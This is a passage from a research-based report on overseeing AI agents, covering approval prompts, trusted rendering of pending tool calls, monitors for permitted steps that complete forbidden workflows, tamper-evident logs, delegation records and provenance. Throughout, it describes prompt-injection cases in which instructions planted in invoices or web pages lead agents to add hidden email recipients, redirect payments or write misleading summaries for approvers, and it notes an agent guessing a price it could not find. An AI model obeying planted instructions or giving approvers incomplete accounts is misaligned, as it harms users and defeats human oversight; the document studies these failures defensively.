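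In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see the effects noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. This is encouraging evidence that agents can correct themselves, but it doesn't establish that a person would spot the damage in a list of changed files. YoloFS also can't hold back a bank payment or a sent email, so the prompt for those actions has to describe the effect in advance.

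### Who writes the description

The description of an action can come from the agent or from trusted software that the agent can't alter, which builds it from the pending tool call. The second method is called trusted rendering.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to email the summary totals to the auditor, but an instruction planted in an invoice leads the agent to blind-copy an outside address. The table adapts an example from Kodathala and colleagues, who tested it with a report sent to the user's boss.

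| | Written by the agent | Rendered from the pending call |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Sending the summary totals to the auditor" | Send email to the auditor and to an outside address |
| Recipients | The auditor | To: the auditor. Blind copy: the outside address |
| Warning | None | This email has two recipients |
| Agent's explanation | The whole prompt | "Sending the summary totals to the auditor", marked as untrusted |

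Everything in the agent's description is true, but it omits the fact that matters. In the original example, 15 language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the rendered card.

Web browsers pose a further problem because a web page supplies the labels on its own buttons and forms. An attacker who controls text on the page can influence both the label and the agent's summary of it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes "Lies-in-the-Loop" attacks, which exploit approval prompts. The attacker may pad the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part is off the screen, or lead the agent to write a misleading summary.

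Irshad and colleagues' browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and file from the form it is about to submit. It checks whether those values came from the user's request or from the page, and displays them on a card in its own interface, which the page can't change. Across 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases without this protection, depending on the language model, and in none with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The approver was simulated, so the results show that the card contained the necessary information but don't show whether people would use it.

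A prompt that excludes the agent's prose is still inadequate if it omits the values that matter. Kodathala and colleagues tested a standard form that tools can use to question users through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both payments ran after the answer "accept". The protocol's specification already tells developers to use a different method for sensitive requests.

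Their own card follows stricter rules. It names every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps field names chosen by the agent apart from the card's own labels. Without that separation, an agent could name a field "Verified by client" and make it look like a statement from the system. In most of the agent runtimes they audited, the developer who builds the prompt makes these choices.

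### Measurements without human subjects

No people took part in the experiments on Agent Step-Up, the gateway described earlier. Kodathala and colleagues used simple programs to simulate approvers, and separately tested language models in that role.

The simulation used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted attack from AgentDojo, an existing set of agent tests. The agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested the attacker's action. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without human approval.

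The simulated approver compared the whole card with the action the task called for and never missed a difference. The researchers regard it as an upper bound on what a person could do. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, a card that included the explanation made no difference, and attacks still succeeded at a rate of 0.54, compared with 0.05 when the explanation was left out. A trusted card can therefore fail if it also shows a persuasive explanation from the agent and the person relies on that instead.

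Showing only part of the action also let more attacks through. With a third simulated approver, which missed some differences at assumed rates, a display of only the payee and amount let through attacks at a rate of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the full card. If a bank's app were the gateway, it might show everything important about a payment, but a similar two-line display for emails would omit the subject, the text and any extra recipients.

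The language-model test used 15 models from nine vendors, with 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless requests that resembled them:

| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models together | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Range across the models | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Requests with a hidden extra recipient refused | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.00 | 0.16 |

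A flaw in the test material caused most of the wrong refusals. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled many messages with placeholder text. The cards showed this text, but the agent's descriptions didn't mention it, and some models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. They gave this reason in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the rate of wrong refusals would have been about 0.02.

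The same flaw doesn't explain the improvement on harmful requests. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful requests. The lowest rate with the card was 88%, for requests in which the attacker had visibly replaced one value with another. Some models accepted the new value when it was plausible.

These results support giving an automated reviewer the actual call instead of the agent's summary. Some of the agent's descriptions were identical for a harmful and a harmless request, so a person couldn't have told the two apart by reading them either. But the models read the whole card each time, which a bookkeeper with forty payments to approve may not do.

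### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A card that accurately describes one call can still leave out harm that built up over earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses a case much like the invented invoice task. The user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

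The user has allowed the agent to send email and has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The agent could send the file if it contained only totals, but the same request breaks the user's restriction once the file contains the raw rows. The paper calls this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action permitted by itself completes something the user has forbidden.

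To detect this, the researchers' system keeps a trusted record of events. A monitor records the tool calls that the agent makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. It also tracks the lineage of each file, meaning everything the file derives from. If the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

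Here *L*(*z*) is the lineage of *z*. The new file inherits the lineage of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This rule is cautious because a sensitive source stays in the lineage even when the monitor can't detect whether the agent used it.

Lineage alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file containing only totals also derives from the raw rows. The monitor also needs a record of what the agent did to the rows, such as adding them up or copying them. It compares the likely effect of the next action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing information doesn't count as evidence of safety.

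The approval prompt then shows:

- the user's restriction in its original words
- the exact tool, file and recipient
- the recorded history of the file
- a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor

The user can open the recorded events behind the statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction.

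### Testing the consequence prompt with people

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
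| Description and exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The log's facts organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The log and the consequence prompt contained the same facts, so comparing them tests organisation alone. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the consequence prompt's organisation may have made no difference.

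It also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, though these are among the cases it seems best suited for. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with either display. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain through several files, and that a small diagram might work better.

People also refused more harmless requests as the displays became more detailed. This would matter more in a company where harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the study's rates held. People shown the consequence prompt would refuse about three more harmful requests than people shown the short description (7.6 instead of 4.5), but also about 58 more harmless ones. The rates probably wouldn't hold, since people who rarely see a harmful request may stop looking for one. The researchers acknowledge this limitation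 and note that they did not preregister their analysis.

The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a real system would have to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did better on violations visible in a single call (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80). When the researchers withheld part of the event record, it caught only 51 of the cumulative ones. A company whose mail system or spreadsheets don't send events to the monitor might see similar results.

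The monitor can also block actions without involving a person. In a test with two small language models as agents, it blocked every action it flagged as a violation or as "unknown". Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The reductions in harm are much larger than any the displays achieved with people, but they come from only 24 attack scenarios, each run several times.

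The paper warns that a summary gives reviewers one more thing to trust, and that a confident but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have read the log. It therefore calls for linking every statement to its evidence and showing every gap as a gap. It also recommends a further study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to see whether people notice.

### Three studies of agents' step-by-step records

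People also rely on displays when they check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web and shows a trace, a written record of its steps with screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive.

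The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand:

| Display | Wrong answers that participants identified | Accuracy on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% |
| A written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% |
| A list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% |

The displays covered different tasks, so task difficulty may partly explain this ranking. But participants' comments also suggest a problem with the flowchart, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An overview can make the approach look sensible while hiding a mistake in one step, as the flawed plans did in the study by He and colleagues.

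For the final study, the researchers made a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged answers with the original display and with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
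| Average time when the participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 48 judgements with each display, so the difference in accuracy amounts to two answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so in this sample the new display didn't help people catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

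People caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants the interval for that effect includes zero. The evidence that they became more confident when they were wrong is slightly stronger, because the interval for that effect just excludes zero. A tool that saves time but makes people more confident in their mistakes could do harm if they then check less.

The new display's list of requirements was based on the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. The display was therefore clearer than the original but no more trustworthy. The ticks may have discouraged people from looking further, which may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The study doesn't test what would happen if independent software checked the requirements.

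The setting may also have hidden a benefit of the better display. Participants could use a browser and had about five minutes for each answer, so many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. A better display might help more when people have less time, or it might only make them accept wrong answers sooner.

### What better displays have done for real people

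Studies with people support adding missing facts more strongly than rearranging facts already shown. Volunteers approved far fewer harmful requests when they could see the exact arguments, the original restriction and the history. Any gain in accuracy from reorganising the same material was small and uncertain in both the approval experiment and the last Magentic-UI study. Both studies had small groups, so better organisation could still have a modest benefit.

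None of these studies compared how real people respond to an agent's description and to a trusted card. A fairly simple experiment could do this, using pairs like the two versions of the auditor email and placing a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones. Until someone runs it, the 0.98 catch rate applies only to language models, and the fall from 0.54 to 0.03 applies only to a simulated approver that never overlooks anything.

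It still makes sense for the invoice company to show the account number beside the one on file, list every recipient of an email, and say where an attachment came from. The bookkeeper can't catch the problem without those facts. But even with the best display in the approval experiment, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful and reviewing them was the only task.

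## Whether a record can prove who authorised an action

A month after the payment to vendor A, an auditor might ask who authorised it. The bookkeeper may not remember the prompt, so the company needs a record made at the time. A log line reading "payment approved" wouldn't be enough.

### What the record should contain

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a list that World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer gave in November 2026. She said that every grant of authority should record:

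- on whose behalf the agent acts, who granted the authority and who will use it
- which acts it permits, and within what limits
- whether one person can act alone or several must act together
- how long it is valid, whether it is still in force, and whether the holder can pass it on

That describes a permission. A record of one approval also needs the content approved, the evidence shown, the policy in force, the time and the action that followed. For the invented payment it might look like this:

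| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company |
| Approver | The bookkeeper, signed in with a personal passkey |
| Entitlement | May release up to 2,000 euros per payment to known suppliers; granted by the finance director |
| Agent and task | Invoice agent, "settle the supplier invoices" |
| Content approved | 1,240 euros to vendor A, account A-3021, invoice 4711, with the digest of the exact call |
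| Evidence shown | A stored copy of the screen, including the account number on file |
| Policy in force | Payments policy, version 7 |
| Time | Shown at 11:49:20, approved at 11:50:02 |
| Decision | Approved once, without edits |
| What followed | Order sent at 11:50:04; accepted by the bank, with its reference number |

The approver's identity is probably the easiest part of the record to get right. Eichholtzer rated existing public infrastructure "strong" at authenticating the person who approves, "partial" at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and "weak" at proving that someone may represent a company. Infrastructure for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". A company can more easily confirm its own staff's authority, because it decides who may approve what, but its bank may have no way to check that decision.

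Agents' logs often omit much of the evidence needed to prove who authorised an action. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so an investigator couldn't have used them to establish whether an approval came before the action.

Some tools aren't designed to record who authorised a plan. *How to Approve AI Coding Plans Before Execution* states that Plannotator, an open-source tool for reviewing a programming agent's plans, doesn't identify an approver or enforce an authorisation policy, and advises anyone who needs a lasting record to put the exact plan in a system such as Git or a pull request. Plannotator's "Approve" button only lets the waiting agent continue, and the tool stores earlier drafts for comparison. This is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but the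 saved drafts don't give a company evidence that somebody with the right authority approved the plan.

### Three strengths of record

The weakest record is an ordinary log line that an administrator can edit. It may be accurate, but an auditor has to trust everyone who could have changed it.

A tamper-evident log chains its entries together with digests. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the system computes:

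*d*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ₋₁)

Each digest depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 40, its digest no longer matches the one used in entry 41, and they would have to recompute every later digest to hide the change. A company that controls the whole log can do this. Shah and Kathrotia therefore don't include an operator who can rewrite the store among the threats their design covers.

The company can close this gap by regularly giving the latest digest to someone else. If the auditor receives it every Friday, the auditor can tell whether the company has since altered anything written before that Friday. The Agent Flight Recorder, a system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish such digests on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

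A chained log can still contain an entry that was false when it was written, and a digital signature offers some protection against that. If the bookkeeper's device signs the approval with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the company can't forge one without the private key. But a signature on one record can't show whether the company has withheld another, such as an earlier refusal by the finance director. A strong system therefore signs each approval and chains the log.

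| Record | What it can establish | Who can rely on it | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable log line | What the log contains now | Someone who trusts everyone able to edit it | A later change |
| Chained log | That entries are unchanged since an outsider received a digest | Anyone who has that digest | An entry that was false when written |
| Signature | That a particular key signed this content | Anyone who has the public key and knows whose it is | Use of the device by someone else, or missing records |

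### A signature doesn't show that anyone read the request

The fingerprint or PIN makes it likely that the bookkeeper was holding the phone, although a colleague who knew the PIN could have signed instead. The signature is valid whether the bookkeeper studied the screen for a minute or didn't look at it. If the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study had signed their decisions, 910 valid signatures would be attached to dangerous commands.

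A login is even weaker evidence that the user authorised a particular action. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov is concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified the user's specific intent. iProov sells identity-verification products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A face scan at the moment of approval would be better evidence of who approved the payment, but not of whether they understood it.

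The stored copy of the screen is more useful here. If the account number isn't on it, the signature is poor evidence that the bookkeeper agreed to pay that account, even if the signed digest covers the number.

### How authority passes from one agent to another

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent or service. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. A single delegation can cover many separate runs. In the invoice task, the chain might be:

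1. Delegation D1: the company authorises the bookkeeper to pay known suppliers up to 2,000 euros at a time.
2. Delegation D2, under D1: the bookkeeper authorises the invoice agent to settle this month's invoices.
3. Delegation D3, under D2: the invoice agent authorises a payment agent to pay invoice 4711.
4. Under D3, the payment agent calls the company's payment service, which logs in to the bank with its own account.

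Each delegation records the one above it, so the auditor can start from the payment and work back to the company. No agent should be able to pass on more than it received. If *P*(D) is the set of actions that a delegation permits, software can check that:

*P*(D3) ⊆ *P*(D2) ⊆ *P*(D1)

If the bank records only the last account used, its log doesn't link a payment to the person who authorised it. The log shows that "payments-service" paid vendor A, whichever employee's agent made the payment. The opposite problem occurs when an agent logs in with a person's own password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes how this looks like an ordinary human login to the website, which has no record that an agent was involved. If an order goes wrong, the evidence points to the customer.

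An investigator might try to rebuild the chain by matching times and accounts. Mishra and Sharad prove that this can't work in general. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the agent two tasks at once: settling the invoices and preparing figures for the auditor. The log shows that the agent read three invoices and sent an email, but either task could account for some of those actions. Let *E* be the recorded events, *C* the links showing which event triggered which, *A* the details such as account, tool and time, and *R* the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log is then:

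*F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *A*)

If the log doesn't record the assignment *R*, two different assignments can produce identical logs. Cleverer analysis therefore can't reliably replace the missing field, though an investigator may well guess correctly in an easy case, such as a day with only one task.

Many logging systems give related calls a shared trace identifier. In simulations by Mishra and Sharad, grouping events by that identifier recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when the agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it often retried. In a third workflow, where each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace, the median was 100%. The paper's text and results table differ on which method produced some of the other figures, so its finer comparisons are less reliable.

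They propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call as it happens. The gateway has to issue the identifier itself and tie it to an authenticated person or service, because otherwise a compromised agent could label its actions with somebody else's delegation. If the identifier is missing, the gateway records "unknown". In a small trial, this added 247 bytes to each event and at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Both researchers work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco.

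The gateway can't record calls that bypass it. Its records show that an action took place under a delegation, but not whether the person wanted it. If a planted sentence in an invoice leads the agent to pay a stranger, the payment appears under the bookkeeper's delegation like any other. By design, the gateway also stores no content, so its records would identify the bookkeeper, the agent and the tool, but not the account number on the screen.

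### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to address this problem. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, every purchase has two signed mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The payment mandate goes to the companies handling the payment and covers the amount and payment method. Each contains a digest of the merchant's signed offer, which links the two mandates.

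If the user is present, a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows them the final purchase, and they sign "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase. If they will be away, they sign "open" mandates that contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price. The agent later signs the closed mandates. The merchant receives both the open and closed checkout mandates and checks that the purchase is within the limits. Like the markers in Agent Authenticator, the signatures show whether the user saw the purchase or the agent chose it under a general permission.

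The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, each containing a digest of the mandate it concerns. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together record both the authorisation and what followed.

Whether this evidence is "non-repudiable", as AP2 describes it, depends on who holds the signing key. The protocol also allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user. The merchant can then prove that the provider vouched for the user's approval. But if the user and the provider disagree about whether the user approved, the signature is only the provider's own statement, and the provider would need other evidence of what the user did.

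The current version of AP2, 0.2, doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, how long anyone must keep the evidence, or how to resolve a dispute. It is meant to help payment networks decide who is liable, but leaves that decision to them. The documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work, so the invoice company couldn't yet rely on AP2 for the way it pays vendor A.

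AP2 isn't a finished standard either. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was handing the protocol to the Alliance, the industry body that develops passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) said in April that it would review and develop AP2 together with Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard. In September, the Alliance's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

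### OAuth extensions for agents

OAuth is the usual way to give an application limited access to an online account without sharing the password. The application receives a token, which it presents with each request. Several extensions that predate today's agents can supply parts of an authorisation record:

| Extension | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | A token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, and can list earlier agents in the chain |
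| Rich authorisation requests | The request specifies what the agent may do, such as placing orders but not changing payment methods |
| Backchannel authentication | The user can approve an action on their phone while the agent waits |
| Proof of possession | The token works only together with the agent's own key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself |

These are published specifications, and vendors have begun to offer them for agents. FusionAuth, which sells login software, added token exchange for agents in version 1.70. Descope's Envoy, the product Help Net Security describes, uses the other three and keeps the customer and the agent separate in each token and log entry. Both descriptions come from product announcements, which show what vendors offer but not how well it works.

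Token exchange provides limited evidence of who authorised an action. Under the 2020 standard, a service considers only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier agents are listed for information only. A token could therefore contain the whole invoice chain without the bank checking whether each agent was entitled to delegate to the next.

The agent-specific rules built on these extensions are much newer. In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, published draft 0.1 of their Personal Agent Protocol, which lets a business verify an agent's identity and tie a session to it. Public bodies are at an earlier stage. Biometric Update reports that the US standards agency NIST received about 650 responses to a February concept paper on agents' identity and was still working out baseline requirements for identifying agents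 and establishing delegation. The International Telecommunication Union scheduled the first in-person meeting of its own group for 30 November.

### When several people share one assistant

All these records depend on the system knowing which person it is dealing with. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies in which the system did not know this. Standard chat formats usually put all human input under one role, "user". If the bookkeeper and the finance director share a session, "yes, go ahead" could have come from either.

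The review found several ways this goes wrong. Families, friends and colleagues shared accounts and could see one another's conversations. Assistants attributed one person's history to another. Voice assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the user, so a bystander could change a request in progress. In one case, two people ran separate sessions of the same application, but the server kept their data in a common store that didn't distinguish between them. Of the 118 risks the review identified, 94 had empirical support from the study that reported them. These counts don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, and just over half the studies were preprints.

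An approval in a shared session may come from someone who has no authority over the resource involved. In the invented company, a new supplier still needs the finance director's approval, and neither the director nor the bookkeeper can authorise the agent to read the other's private mail. Agreement among everyone in the chat wouldn't change that. The harness needs a list of who may approve actions on each resource. It also has to check who is approving each action, since the person who opened the session may have left the room.

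If a payment needs two approvers, the record should contain a separate decision from each of them on the same digest. If they share a login, the record can't prove that two people approved, because one person could have clicked twice.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is the part of the EU AI Act that deals most directly with logs. Like Article 14, it covers only high-risk systems, and none of its requirements apply before December 2027. As adopted in 2024, it requires that these systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

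Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require logs to identify the approver or include what they saw, the policy version or the chain of delegation. It doesn't require signatures or chained digests either. Other articles require providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs of an agent that ranks job applicants could probably satisfy Article 12 without proving who approved a particular rejection. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so its records would depend on accounting rules, the bank's requirements and the company's own choices.

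### What full records cost

Faults often start outside the tool calls, which is a reason to record more than those calls. Shah and Kathrotia tested 120 simulated runs with deliberate faults, such as an agent reusing an approval after returning to an earlier state. A log of tool calls alone was enough to identify the step where the fault began in 16.7% of runs, compared with 98.3% for their full records. Removing the fields for approvals and for the state of the model's server from the full records lowered the figure to 65%. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them, so real failures would probably be harder to trace.

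A run that produces a thousand text records of about 500 bytes each needs only half a megabyte of storage, but a service with a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte daily. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. A company could save screenshots only for approvals, where what the person saw matters most.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the record of one payment includes an employee's name and working pace, a supplier's bank details and perhaps other people's data that was on the screen. AP2 limits this exposure by giving each party only the parts of the record it needs. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a protected store and putting only digests in the log.

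A plain digest of a short text can leak the text, because someone who knows the format can try every plausible amount until one matches. A keyed digest prevents this by also depending on a secret, but outsiders then need the secret to check it. AP2 avoids the problem by including a signature with a random component in the text before computing the digest. Storing the text separately also lets the company delete personal data without breaking the chain. After deletion, the digest can confirm a surviving copy of the text but can't be used to recover it.

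### Blame for a nominal review

A more complete record may make it easier to blame the wrong person. If a bookkeeper approves 400 requests a day and one of them pays a stranger, the log contains the bookkeeper's name, signature and the exact time of approval. Investigators tend to start with the person named in the log, which may not mention the manager who set the workload or the designer who left the account number off the screen.

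Shah and Kathrotia warn that tracing a technical failure isn't the same as allocating legal or organisational responsibility. According to a theoretical analysis they cite, no rule for assigning responsibility within a team of people and agents can satisfy four basic requirements at once if the team's combined autonomy exceeds a certain threshold and its members keep reacting to one another. This result probably doesn't apply to something as simple as a single payment approval, but it may be more relevant to a long session in which the agent proposes, the user edits and the agent revises.

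The law doesn't yet settle whether a record can prove who authorised an action. At a conference covered by Biometric Update, payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Legislators and courts have also developed a large body of law on delegation, but they did so for human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson expects new regulation will be needed.

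Keeping fewer records wouldn't protect the bookkeeper, since the company would still know who was on duty. It would be fairer for the company to record the conditions of the review too: how many requests the bookkeeper had that day, how long each was open, what the screen showed, and who chose the policy and the display. A record of 400 requests open for a few seconds each would be good evidence that the review was nominal and that responsibility lies largely with whoever arranged the work. These records are also workplace surveillance, so the company should limit who can see them and for what purpose.

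The company could also add a "can't judge" button that sends the request to someone better placed to decide. With only "allow" and "deny", a bookkeeper who doesn't recognise the account number still has to choose one. If they choose "allow", the record looks the same as if they had checked the number.

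## Whether a system can tell who wrote each instruction

A signed record can prove that a bookkeeper approved a payment to account B-8846, but it doesn't show how that account number got into the plan. The bookkeeper may have typed it, or the agent may have copied it from an invoice where a stranger had planted it.

The harness can usually identify whether a piece of text came in from the user, a file-reading tool, saved memory or another agent. But it joins these pieces into one sequence before sending them to the model, and the model can draw on any part of that sequence when it writes the next step of a plan. A single step may therefore blend several sources, and a list of the inputs doesn't show which source produced which word.

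### Three questions about one plan step

Suppose the approved plan contains the step "Pay invoice 4711: 620 euros to vendor A, account B-8846". The agent had proposed 1,240 euros, and the bookkeeper changed the amount. The company has account A-3021 on file for vendor A, but the invoice includes a sentence saying that the bank details have changed.

| Question | Answer for this step | Evidence that would settle it |
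|---|---|---|
| Who typed these words? | The bookkeeper typed "620", and the agent wrote the rest | Saved drafts, with the author of each change |
| Which source supplied the account number? | The sentence in the invoice | A link from the value to the document |
| What made the agent choose this payment? | The request to settle the invoices, the sentence in the invoice, or both | A comparison with what the agent would have done without the sentence |

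The agent typed the account number, but the number came from the invoice. The user had already asked for a payment, so the sentence in the invoice probably wasn't the reason for making one, but it may well be the reason the money would go to B-8846.

None of these answers shows that the source was a good basis for the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from whatever influenced it. It points out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

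### Role labels and saved drafts

Role labels are the simplest evidence of who wrote a text, but the "user" label can cover text from the harness itself or from several people sharing a session. To identify the author, the harness has to keep a separate field and fill it in from the login, not from the text.

When a person and an agent edit a plan together, the harness can save every draft with the name of whoever changed it and compare each draft with the next. In the payment step, the comparison would show that the bookkeeper replaced "1,240" with "620". The three digests that Guarded Commits stores for an edit would let an auditor confirm that nobody had altered those drafts since.

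The comparison has to be finer than line by line. A history that records only the last person to change each line would show the bookkeeper as the author of the whole step, including an account number the bookkeeper never changed.

Even an exact history of a draft shows only who entered each change, which is weaker evidence of where the change came from. If the bookkeeper writes in the chat that vendor A delivered half the goods and should get half the money, the agent types "620" and the history lists the agent as the author, although the bookkeeper made the decision. If the bookkeeper pastes an account number from a fraudulent email, the history lists the bookkeeper as the author.

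### Recording links between steps

Structural provenance covers more of the path by recording which data each step used and produced. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing the origin of data, to cover the work of AI agents. The standard's basic elements are pieces of data, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT links each tool run to the agent that performed it and to the model queries that informed it. It also links each of those queries to its prompt, response and model settings.

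Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, an agent chooses a print setting from several scored options, and its choice affects the next layer. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a user can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, then follow the links back to the sensor data and forward to the later layers that depended on that choice. The evaluation consists of five example queries, which show that the links can be followed but don't measure how often they lead someone to the true origin of an error.

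In the invoice task, such a record would connect the payment to the model's response, the response to the prompt, and the prompt to the invoice. But the prompt would also contain the user's request, the other invoices and perhaps saved memory. Because the record links the whole prompt to the whole response, the auditor would get only a list of texts that might have led to the payment.

The record could also mislead a reader about who wrote the step. PROV-AGENT attributes whatever an agent's tools produce to the agent, which here would include the account number that came from the invoice. It associates people with a campaign, its broadest unit of work, so it would need an extension to record that the bookkeeper changed one figure. Souza and colleagues mention an earlier extension, PROV-DfA, that records human actions in workflows that people steer.

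They also say that such a record can show which input "led" an agent to a decision. The recorded links support only the weaker claim that the agent had that input when it decided.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer that runs agents and controls their access to tools and data. The layer links each model query to the tool call, the permission decision, any human answer and the outside effect that followed. The paper contrasts these links with causal tests and states that the system "makes no such semantic-causation claim".

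Such links can still rule out some explanations. For every model query, Agent libOS records which version of each stored object entered the model's context, whether it shortened any objects, and which ones it left out and why. If the plan is one of those objects, the record shows whether the agent was working from the bookkeeper's edited version or from an earlier draft. If neither the invoice nor anything derived from it had entered the context when the agent wrote the step, the invoice can't have supplied the account number.

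Agent libOS also attaches trust labels to data. When it combines several sources, the result gets the lowest trust level among them, and the system never drops a label just because the model appears to have ignored that source. This is cautious, but once the agent has read one outside invoice, everything it writes from that context gets the invoice's low trust level, including the parts that came from the user.

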